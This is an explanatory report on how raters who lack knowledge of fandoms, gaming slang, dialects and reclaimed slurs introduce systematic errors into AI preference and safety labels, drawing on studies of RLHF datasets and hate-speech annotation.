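# Raters Who Do Not Know the Subculture: Systematic Error in Preference and Safety Labels

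## What raters are asked to judge, and what they need to know

Developers of AI chatbots train and test their models partly on human judgments. A rater (many papers say annotator) either reads two answers to the same request and records which one is better, called a preference label, or reads a text and records whether it is harmful, called a safety label. Both kinds of label depend on the rater understanding the text. Someone who has never played a particular game, read any fan fiction or heard a particular dialect can mistake a joke for a threat, or a faithful story for a careless one.

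Subculture illiteracy means not knowing the slang, references, conventions or genre rules that a community uses to read its own material. A misreading is a label that is wrong because the rater lacks such knowledge, as opposed to one that reflects different values. Misreadings matter more than ordinary slips because outsiders tend to lack the same knowledge and so err in the same direction. Most of the research on this comes from hate-speech labelling, with less on preference labels and very little on fandoms.

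### How a judgment enters a model

Developers usually use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since revised) divides RLHF into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests, then collects people's preferences between answers and trains a reward model on them, and finally uses the reward model to adjust the language model.

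A reward model takes in a request and an answer and returns a score. It is trained to score the answers raters chose above the ones they rejected, using a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the last step as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering the probability of the others. In that step the reward model, rather than the raters, scores the chatbot's new answers, so any mistake the raters made consistently becomes part of the scoring.

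Companies rarely show what their rating tasks look like, but Nvidia has. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Each rater saw a conversation and two candidate replies from different models, and chose a point on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with a separate option for "neither response is valid". The rater also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Raters could search the web but not consult a chatbot.

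The team trained a reward model on the English-language part of these labels and used it to retrain a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This raised the Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. The English reward model favoured a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was long. For a reward model trained on the multilingual part, the drop was only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two parts of the data differed in vendor, language and source of prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to the raters alone, but it shows that reward models from the same project can differ in how much answer length affects their scores.

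To label a text for safety, a rater may answer a yes-or-no question, score the text on a scale, or name the type of harm and its target. Developers use these labels to train filters, build test sets, and teach chatbots what to refuse.

Red-teaming also involves rating whole conversations. One person tries to make a model behave badly, and then that person or someone else scores how well the attempt worked. The scorer has to work out what the attacker wanted and whether the model supplied it. Fiction makes both harder to judge. If the attacker asks for a poison recipe in the voice of a game's villain, a reply that lists ingredients found only in the game is harmless, but a working recipe under an invented name is a serious failure. A scorer who does not know the game may not be able to tell them apart.

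### How common niche material is

Requests of this sort are common in WildChat, the best public record of what people type into ChatGPT. The Allen Institute for AI gathered these conversations by offering free access to the chatbot in exchange for consent to publish. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied the first release, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. They classed 195,271 of 573,453 English conversations (34%) as requests for fiction. Of these, 95,450 (49%) were fan fiction, meaning stories that borrow characters or settings from existing works, and 52,231 (27%) were sexually explicit. The two categories overlap. Including conversations outside fiction, 57,724 were explicit.

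An OpenAI model, o4-mini, classified each conversation from its first three exchanges. The three authors checked its labels against 300 conversations they had labelled by hand. Its fiction labels were rarely wrong (97% precision), but it identified only 85% of the fan fiction and 69% of the explicit material, so those two counts are probably low.

A bigger worry is that 2% of the users in the fiction subset produced more than 80% of its conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. Heavy users also skew the ranking of fandoms. *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 horror game in the form of a school romance, accounts for 22,381 conversations, and one person restarted the same scene from it thousands of times. With one conversation per user, it drops far down the list, and *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* move up. The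 34% figure is therefore a fair description of traffic on this one site but a poor estimate of what ChatGPT users in general do. Even 7.1% is about one conversation in fourteen, though, and a developer who samples prompts from logs is sampling traffic, including the conversations of heavy users. Wang and colleagues took the general prompts for their preference data from WildChat, sampling by topic and complexity after filtering out unsafe items.

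### One request, from prompt to reward

Gupta and colleagues reproduce a WildChat request for a scene from *Persona 4*, a Japanese role-playing game. The user wants two of its characters, Naoto and Kanji, to reveal that they are evil. Naoto should be a "sadistic, sensual, manipulative" diva and Kanji a power-hungry brute. They should be devoted to each other, and both should get new outfits.

To understand the prompt, a rater has to know that these are existing characters and roughly what they are like. In the game, Naoto is a composed young detective and Kanji is a rough-looking boy with a gentle side, so the user is asking for a deliberate reversal. It also helps to know that fans have long paired the two (they call such a pairing a "ship") and that listing extreme traits is a normal way to request this kind of story. To a rater who knows none of this, the prompt looks like a random list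 of adjectives.

GPT-4 answered with a 332-word screenplay. It opens in the food court of a department store, Junes, where the other members of the "Investigation Team" are chatting when the two villains walk in arm in arm and announce themselves. Suppose a rater compares this with another model's answer, which is set in a ruined castle during a storm, has more elaborate prose, and leaves out the rest of the cast. A rater who knows the game will recognize the food court as the group's regular headquarters and see that the first answer includes the right characters, but one who doesn't may well think the food court is a mistake because it seems an odd place for supervillains to appear.

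The rater then has to choose between the versions. The dialogue in GPT-4's version is blunt, and the characters say aloud that they make a great couple. Gupta and colleagues call this "almost comically on the nose" but point out that the prompt is just as over the top, so the story gives the user what they asked for. A rater who applies the standards of a short-story prize will mark it down. Suppose the rater picks the castle and enters +2.

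A conventional reward model is trained on the +2 but not on the written reason. The score doesn't show whether the rater considered the food court and disliked it or didn't know what it was. If enough raters choose the same way, the reward model will favour atmospheric scenery over fidelity to the source, even for games that none of them saw in the sample.

A safety rater reading the same exchange needs to know that the characters are high-school students, which isn't in the prompt. That fact changes how a rule on sexual content applies to a request for a "sensual" scene. Knowing the game can lead a rater to judge an item more harmful or less harmful.

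The example also casts some doubt on an assumption behind the whole method. According to Lambert, a core intuition for why preference data works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That seems right for prose style. But a language model has read about more fictional worlds than any rater, and it may know much more than the rater about whether a scene fits *Persona 4*. A web search will settle where the characters meet, but only if the rater suspects there is something to look up.

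### Votes and agreement coefficients

Developers collect several labels per item and merge them. For yes-or-no labels, they commonly use a majority vote, so a comment that two raters mark as benign and one marks as harmful goes into the dataset as benign. Graded scales allow other rules. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to each other and rounded their average. They dropped the item if those three were more than two points apart, or if any rater had chosen "neither response is valid".

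Suppose five raters compare the two *Persona* scenes, with the food court as the first reply and the castle as the second. Two know the game and enter −3 and −2. The other three enter +1, +2 and +2. A plain average is 0, a tie. The rule in HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the three closest ratings, +1, +2 and +2, which average 1.67 and round to +2. The castle wins, and the two informed ratings are discarded as outliers. The rule helps when the outlier is a careless rater, but it cannot distinguish a careless rater from a knowledgeable one.

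To check whether labels are dependable, researchers measure how often raters agree. The raw percentage can overstate reliability, because raters who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Suppose two raters each label 100 comments and each mark 10 as harmful, but only 5 comments are marked harmful by both. They agree on 5 harmful and 85 benign comments, or 90% of the total. By chance alone, they would both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "benign" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa, the most common agreement coefficient for two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters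 and to graded scales.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. That is very high for judgments of quality, but they attribute it partly to the removal of outliers and contested items, so it reflects agreement only among the ratings that remained.

A high agreement coefficient does not show that labels are accurate, because raters may share the same ignorance. *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 16 Supervision Engineering* (2025), a set of university course slides, rightly warns that agreement on preference data "measures shared values, not accuracy", but goes too far in saying that such data has no correct answer. People can reasonably differ over which *Persona* scene is more enjoyable, but whether the food court belongs in the game is a matter of fact, and three raters who all get it wrong will agree perfectly.

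### Who the raters are

Lambert writes that the preference data for the most popular models comes from professional workforces, usually through specialist vendors. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and knows of no open model, as of 2026, released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to produce it. Companies also seldom publish the instructions they give raters. OpenAI published a set in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but later deleted it. *Lecture 8*, by Lambert, includes a recovered copy.

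HelpSteer3-Preference describes its rater qualifications in more detail than most papers do. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience, and raters of other languages needed fluency. The general category, which would include a fan-fiction request in English, had no comparable requirement.

Academic papers are more open, but only about some details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers from the main conferences and journals on language technology between 2018 and 2025, and found 2,667 separate labelling tasks. The papers reported where the raters came from in 90.4% of tasks and their level of expertise in 86.5%. They released usable guidelines in 34.1%, stated the raters' proficiency in the language in 24.0%, and mentioned any training in 18.7%. Studies that used raters to evaluate a model's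 output disclosed less than studies that built a dataset. The sample favours papers that mention human labelling in the title or abstract, so the field as a whole may disclose less.

The expertise figure needs some care because two people classifying raters' expertise from the same paper agreed only 52.1% of the time, with an alpha of 0.353. The scheme also has a category for tasks that need no specialised knowledge, and its instructions give preference judgments on everyday content as an example. An outsider is likely to misjudge whether a fan-fiction scene counts as everyday content. None of the scheme's 26 categories specifically covers whether raters knew the community that a text came from. Papers on hate speech, humour and similar social topics did not use expert raters more often than the rest, although one might expect them to pay the most attention to such knowledge.

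### Models as raters

A growing share of labels comes from models rather than people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares two answers against a written principle, and its choice replaces the rater's. Models now also write most of the example answers used for training. Academic studies find that machine preference labels do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows the mix of human and machine preference labels used for the latest models.

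Safety labelling is easier to observe, at least in WildChat. Its "toxic" labels come from two automatic filters, OpenAI's moderation tool and an open program called Detoxify, and one flagged turn is enough to mark a whole conversation as toxic. According to counts from Gupta and colleagues, the filters marked 35% of the fiction conversations and about 7% of everything else. Fiction makes up a third of the English conversations but 71% of those marked toxic. Much of that fiction is presumably explicit material that the filters caught correctly, but the counts don't show how much of it is villains acting in character.

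Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and machine data is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and machine data is the reverse. Noise means scattered errors, which a developer can reduce by collecting more labels, and bias means errors that lean one way. The rule may well hold for most everyday requests, but it fails when the raters all lack the same piece of knowledge, because their errors then lean one way too.

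## Misunderstanding, disagreement and having no opinion

A label depends on what the rater thinks the item means and on the standard the rater applies to that meaning. Suppose a rater marks the comment "that boss absolutely murdered us" as violent. The rater may think an employer killed people. Or the rater may know that a boss is a powerful enemy in a video game, but object to violent wording in a children's app. The label is the same in both cases, but the rater misunderstood the comment only in the first.

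Let m(x) be the meaning a rater gives to an item x, and let s be the rule the rater uses to turn meanings into labels. The label is then s(m(x)). A dataset usually contains only the label, so a developer who sees two raters disagree can't tell whether they differ in m or in s.

Subculture illiteracy is a gap in knowledge that affects m. It is relative to the item being rated, since someone who can recite the family trees of Middle-earth may not understand a *Minecraft* chat. Everyone is illiterate in most subcultures, including the people who write rating instructions. The gap doesn't always produce a wrong label, because the rater may guess the meaning, look it up, or misread the item and still choose the right label by luck.

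### Other explanations for an odd label

A label may look odd because the rater misunderstood the content, held a different standard, had no opinion, or was in a temporary state such as fatigue.

The best evidence that raters apply different standards comes from hate-speech labelling. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In the test portion, they disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so the only dispute was whether the post was hateful or offensive. Two raters who labelled such a post differently had usually highlighted much the same words, and sometimes exactly the same ones. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the raters read the same content but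 had different thresholds for calling it hate speech.

That is persuasive for the 405 posts, but it doesn't cover the other 545, where at least one rater saw nothing wrong. Two people can also highlight the same word and read it differently. An insider and an outsider would both highlight a slur that the insider's community uses affectionately, because the label depends on that word however they read it. The overlap is therefore good evidence that raters weren't skimming carelessly, but much weaker evidence that they understood the posts.

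In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political survey questions correlated poorly with their own answers months later. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contains many of them. A rater who doesn't know a subculture can produce either a non-attitude or a misreading, depending on whether they notice that they don't know it. Someone who realises they don't know the *Persona 4* characters may pick a scene more or less at random, while someone who thinks the food court is a mistake will confidently pick the castle.

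Passing states are the least studied of the four. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater state shift as a sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control that working conditions help to cause. They hypothesize that raters under strain from distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort, and they propose a plan for testing this. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ. If f were 20% and δ were 15 percentage points, the rise would be 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove it. Unlike a misreading, the effect should fade when the rater recovers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is still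 unknown whether strain alters preference labels.

Missing context is a simpler cause of odd labels. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) lists it alongside subjectivity and sloppiness in a taxonomy of disagreement over offensive tweets. It differs from subculture illiteracy because even an expert can't supply it. A rater who knows the slang still can't tell who sent a message to whom if the screen doesn't show it.

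### Explain the term and ask again

A developer can test for a misreading by collecting a label, explaining the unfamiliar term or convention, and asking the same rater to label the item again. If the label changes, the rater had probably misread the item. If it stays the same, either it reflects the rater's standard or the explained term made no difference. Repeating some items without an explanation helps to show how often labels change for other reasons.

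| Source of the label | Same item again, no explanation | Same item again, after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | Usually the same label | Often a different label |
| Different standard | Same label | Same label |
| No opinion | Label varies | Label varies, or follows the tone of the explanation |
| Passing state | Label changes once the state has passed | As without an explanation |

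Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *VariErr NLI*, a study of natural language inference, where raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, without names, and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

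By that rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing them raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, but the average item still had 1.5 labels, which means that much of the disagreement did not come from error. But language inference needs little subcultural knowledge. The raters also learned only what their colleagues could tell them, so four raters with the same gap in knowledge would have approved one another's mistakes. *EVADE* (2025) adapts the approach to explanations from language models, which might fill some gaps that the raters share.

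Explanations can persuade raters as well as inform them, which is their main weakness. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), raters looked for sponsored posts on social media, sometimes with ChatGPT-generated explanations. The proportion of posts they marked as sponsored rose by 9.46% because of the explanations. Some of that increase may be better detection, but reading a list of reasons why a post looks like an advertisement also makes raters more inclined to call it one.

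It's better to explain what a term means and how people use it without adding a verdict such as "this is harmless slang", which gives the rater the answer. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, raters read one or more definitions of a term and judge whether any of them fits its use in a sentence. They can also answer "I don't know / Unclear". Developers could borrow this step and ask raters for a short paraphrase of the item before and after they read the explanation. If a rater changes the label but not the paraphrase, the explanation is more likely to have persuaded the rater than to have corrected a misunderstanding.

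Testing whether discussion improves labels requires a control group, because people sometimes correct themselves on a second look. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Answers improved detectably when workers discussed the case, but not when they only took a second look or saw how others had voted. The two control conditions had only 24 and 26 participants, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

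Discussion can't replace an explanation from someone with the relevant knowledge, though. When workers thought a case needed expertise, groups that reached agreement were less likely to agree on the correct answer. This result rests on the 25 sentences with known answers, but the same could plausibly happen with slang, because three people who have never met a term can talk one another into the same wrong reading.

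Developers also have to track individual raters, because the group's agreement can mislead. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, had raters mark a range of acceptable toxicity scores for each of 50 Wikipedia comments, instead of a single score. A wide range showed that a rater was unsure, and ranges that didn't overlap showed disagreement. Showing the preceding comment narrowed the ranges by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth of comments, but disagreement across all the comments rose by 3.54%. The rise is small, but plausibly people who understand an item better may discover that their standards differ. In the system Chen and Zhang propose, wide ranges trigger a search for context and disagreement triggers a discussion, but neither would happen if the raters all confidently misread an item in the same way.

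### Three hard cases

Two friends lose a match and one types "kys", short for "kill yourself", to the other. A rater who doesn't know the abbreviation may mark the message as benign. If an explanation gives only the literal meaning, the rater will probably switch to harmful. If it adds that some players use the phrase as crude banter, the rater may switch back. Because the label depends on what the explanation includes, the explanation should cover the literal meaning, the banter and the phrase's use as real abuse. A rater who knows all this and still marks the message as harmful, perhaps because the sender can't be sure how the friend is coping, understands the message and is applying a standard of harm. If the screen shows only the three letters, with no sign that the two are friends, even a lifelong player has to guess how the message was meant.

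On fan-fiction sites, the tag "dead dove: do not eat" warns that a story contains the dark material its other tags list. The phrase comes from the sitcom *Arrested Development*, in which a man opens a bag with those words on it and finds a dead dove. A rater who doesn't know the tag may think it signals animal cruelty or means nothing. Learning its meaning could make a safety rater more lenient, because the writer has warned readers, or stricter, because the story is darker than it first seemed. Raters who understand the tag may still disagree about whether fiction about abuse is acceptable. The effect on a preference label is easier to predict. If a user asks for a "dead dove" story and one answer ends with everyone rescued, a rater who knows the tag has a good reason to mark that answer down.

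A slur by an unknown author is the hardest of the three. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using among themselves a word that others use to insult them. A rater can learn from an explanation that a friendly reading is possible, but not whether this author belongs to the group, so the rater has to assume something about the author. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes such unstated assumptions as a possible source of meaningful disagreement, and cites an experiment in which information about a writer's probable race or dialect changed the labels. Attitudes to reclaimed words also vary within the communities concerned, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) emphasises. A rater who changes a label after reading the explanation may therefore only have replaced one guess with another. Often the right answer is that nobody can tell from the text alone, but raters can't give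 that answer on a form that offers only "harmful" and "benign".

### Whether a misreading is an error

A label can be wrong by the rater's own standard, without any appeal to someone else's values. The argument has four premises:

1. The task asks the rater to judge what the writer communicated.
2. What the writer communicated depends partly on conventions that the writer shares with the intended readers.
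3. The rater did not know one of these conventions and so took the item to mean something else.
4. With the correct meaning in mind, the rater would have applied the same standard and given a different label.

If all four premises are true, the rater has made a mistake and would say so after learning the facts. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims, which can be tested one item at a time by explaining the item to the rater and asking for a new label. Premise 2 is hard to deny for a word like "boss", although conventions vary within a community and a bully can exploit them by claiming to have been joking. Premise 1, which the developer chooses when writing the task, is the easiest to challenge.

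Many researchers would object to calling such a label an error. Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and treated any disagreement as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises the case against this. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that in language inference it persists as researchers collect more ratings. Proponents of perspectivism want datasets to preserve raters' differing opinions. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), Munir, Mah and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and take a similar position. They criticise what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which statistical methods treat raters as faulty instruments and differing views as error. They want dataset builders to map the diversity of human experience instead of seeking one right answer.

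The perspectivists are right about standards, but their argument doesn't apply to every reading of a text. There may be no correct degree of offensiveness, but "boss" in a gaming chat doesn't mean an employer. Munir and colleagues themselves complain that developers choose raters for their speed, past accuracy and agreement with others, and overlook the contextual expertise sensitive material requires. They also note that AI safety systems fail to decode the slang of Generation Alpha, today's children and younger teenagers. Both complaints make sense only if some readers understand the material better than others.

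Perspectivism guards against the danger that a majority could dismiss any unpopular judgment as a misunderstanding. Explaining an item to the rater and asking for a new label also limits this danger, because the rater decides whether to change the label. But preserving every label can record misreadings as a group's perspective, and a model trained on those labels will learn that the group disapproves of things its members misunderstood.

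A better objection is that outsiders also read these texts and can be hurt by them. Someone bereaved by suicide who sees "kys" in a public chat will find little comfort in knowing that the players were friends. If the developer wants to know how strangers will react, the outsider's label is sound evidence, while the experienced player's may be misleading.

For public posts this objection succeeds, and premise 1 fails unless the instructions say whose understanding counts. The objection is weaker for a private conversation with a chatbot, where the person who asked for the "dead dove" story is usually its only reader. It also doesn't excuse labels that miss harm, because an outsider who sees nothing wrong with a coded threat is a poor guide to how its target will feel.

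Developers could ask raters separately what the writer was telling the intended readers and how a stranger would react. At present, raters often have to work out which question they are answering. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), researchers consulted their hate-speech raters about disagreements and found that they had interpreted the labels differently. In a survey that *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites, more than two-thirds of crowdworkers believed that knowing the purpose of a task would help them do it.

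### Why consistency checks miss a misreading

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether a rater's response reflects a preference, and sort responses into four types. A non-attitude contains no information about the rater's values. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important, so it contains some information but may not last. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the rating process, as when a rater gives a decent score to a chatbot that has only repeated the question. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude and tends to be stable over time and across wordings.

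Ghafouri and colleagues examined inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In 44 cases, the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They selected only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

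Some of the cases may instead involve missing knowledge. One supposed non-attitude concerned an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find by GPS. The rater scored it 89 once and 15 another time, and the researchers found no difference in quality to explain the gap. But a rater who didn't know the hobby's rules at first and looked them up between the two ratings could produce the same gap.

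The same doubt applies to their harm data, from the PluriHarms dataset. It includes two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one mentioning ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output. One rater scored the first at 100 for harm and the second at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the rater formed a preference on the spot and that the wording shaped it, but a rater who knows nothing about reactors might not realise that the second request is dangerous. Scores differed by more than 30 points for 24.2% of raters on the reactor pair and 22.2% on a pair about reverse-engineering software, compared with 5.0% on a pair about Goldman Sachs. Explaining the technical terms and asking again would show how much of the difference in scores came from misunderstanding.

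Removing inconsistent raters from the study flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency as the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. Raters below the median on this ratio gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than raters above it.

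The 18.6% figure may combine two separate comparisons. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, while the two counts together come to 18.7%. Drawing from a random half would also change some close calls, so inconsistency may not explain every change.

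A rater who misreads an item the same way each time passes these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can't reveal someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and the same is true of someone who misunderstands the item itself. A rater who thinks the tag "dead dove" refers to animal cruelty will probably think so again next week, even if the answers are reordered, and will apply the idea to every story with the tag. Rewording the item exposes the mistake only if the new version replaces the tag with plain language, and the rater's changed answer would then look like a constructed preference. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing a rater's agreement with themselves and with others to distinguish differences of perspective from error, but a stable misreading would look like a difference of perspective under this method too.

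The inconsistency ratio can be lower for a rater who misreads messages than for one who understands them. Suppose five messages contain "kys", three of them banter between friends and two of them abuse. An outsider who reacts only to the letters scores them 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90, with a variance of 6. An insider who can tell banter from abuse scores them 10, 95, 15, 90 and 10, with a variance of 1,574. If random draws from either rater's scores have a variance of 900, the outsider's ratio is below 0.01 and the insider's is 1.75. A filter that removes raters with high ratios would keep the outsider and drop the insider. Raters who react to keywords would also seem both more consistent and more alarmed. The PluriHarms data have this pattern, but they don't establish that keyword reactions cause it.

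Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding raters who interpret things differently but consistently by interviewing them about how they reach their judgments, or by using differential item functioning analysis. This analysis is used to find items on which two groups of raters diverge even though their underlying views are similar. It could flag a "dead dove" story that fan-fiction readers and other raters score differently despite agreeing about ordinary fiction. But it only works if the developer has recruited enough fan-fiction readers to form one group and knows which raters they are.

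## Amplified harm: dialect and reclaimed slurs

Amplified harm occurs when outsider raters see harm in an item that insiders judge benign. Subculture illiteracy can cause it, but so can prejudice, caution or a stricter standard. The evidence comes from labels for hate speech and other offensive language, not from preference labels.

### How a word comes to look like an attack

A rater who can't follow a message has to judge it by the parts they recognise, such as a slur, a swearword or grammar they associate with rudeness. Suppose nine in ten messages an outsider has seen with a certain slur were insults, while in an insider's group chats only one in ten were. If both read a new message with no author's name, the outsider will probably mark it as harmful and the insider will not. Both guesses are reasonable given the messages each rater has seen, but the outsider goes wrong by assuming that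 the new one comes from the same kind of conversation.

Automatic filters make a similar mistake. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared sentences that mean the same thing in different dialects. Perspective, a widely used filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among, but not exclusive to, Black Americans, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Crowdworkers who saw only the text of each comment labeled Perspective's training data.

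Sometimes a word that is a slur in one dialect has an ordinary meaning in another. One post in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* reads "Smoking 20 f*gs at once is insanity", and in Britain the word means cigarettes. Perspective's score for the post, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 higher than the share of LGBTQIA+ raters who would want it reported if an LGBTQIA+ person had written it.

### Telling raters about the dialect

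Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They used a word-based detector to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.36). This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, particularly since the builders of the first collection had started from a list of hate-speech terms. But filters trained on the labels treated the dialects differently. A filter trained on the first collection flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

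The team then ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, which the team had inferred from the dialect. Each condition used different workers. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The results for AAE tweets were:

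| What workers saw | Number of workers | Offensive to you: yes | Offensive to anyone: yes | Offensive to anyone: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 26.9% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 143 | 23.2% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 81 | 18.0% | 30.1% | 41.4% |

With "maybe" counted as half a yes, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both treatment groups. The average for "offensive to you" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 among workers who saw the likely race. It fell less among those who saw the dialect, and that drop was not statistically significant.

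So a line of information can remove about a quarter of the "yes" labels, a large effect for such a simple change. It's less clear that better understanding caused the drop. The instructions for both treatment groups stated that one form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. In the race condition, a worked example containing the n-word was already marked as not toxic. Workers therefore got a strong hint about the answer along with a fact about the dialect. About three-quarters of them were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers.

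The experiment also had no panel of AAE speakers to judge which tweets were harmless, so some of the labels that disappeared may have been correct. The largest change came on the question of whether a tweet could be offensive to anyone. Dialect should hardly affect that answer, because somebody will take offence at the n-word whoever writes it. Workers may have instead answered whether they thought the tweet was really offensive.

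### When attitudes explain the label

If raters amplified harm only because they didn't know AAE, their opinions about Black people shouldn't affect their ratings much. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two studies. In the first, 641 American crowdworkers rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were in AAE, five contained swearwords, and five were anti-Black but contained no slurs or dialect. In the second, 173 workers rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rated each post.

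Workers also rated their agreement with statements on the Modern Racism Scale, for example that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem. In the first study, workers with higher scores rated the AAE posts as more racist, but not as more offensive. In the second, the link between scale scores and offensiveness ratings fell just short of statistical significance, while conservative workers rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. Conservative workers also rated posts containing the reclaimed form of the n-word as more racist.

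The same scale predicted missed harm far more strongly. Its correlation with racism ratings for the five anti-Black posts was −0.57, so workers with higher scores saw much less racism in them. One of those posts reads "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Understanding it requires no knowledge of slang, so unfamiliarity with the dialect does not fully explain why a worker would excuse it and then find racism in a tweet about flowers and a gift card. *Annotators with Attitudes* offers one possible explanation, that some people treat any sign of a person's race as racist in itself. Explaining the dialect to them would not change that standard.

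The swearing posts are a milder example of the same point. Everyone can understand a complaint that mosquito bites "fucking hurt", but workers who valued tradition or "proper" English found such posts more offensive, presumably because they object to swearing.

Ignorance is still a plausible part of the explanation. Neither study measured how well workers knew AAE. People who resent a group probably spend less time with its members and learn less about how they talk, so the raters who hold racist beliefs may also be the ones who know little about the dialect.

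Black and white workers did not differ in how offensive they found AAE posts, which is harder to reconcile with the ignorance account. Race is only a rough guide to dialect, since many Black Americans don't speak AAE and many white people online borrow from it. The five AAE posts in the first study also contained no swearwords or slurs, so little in them would alarm an outsider. But the second study did include posts with swearwords and slurs, and it didn't find a difference either. Despite the caveat about race and dialect, these results are a reason to doubt that recruiting Black raters will by itself correct the labels for AAE.

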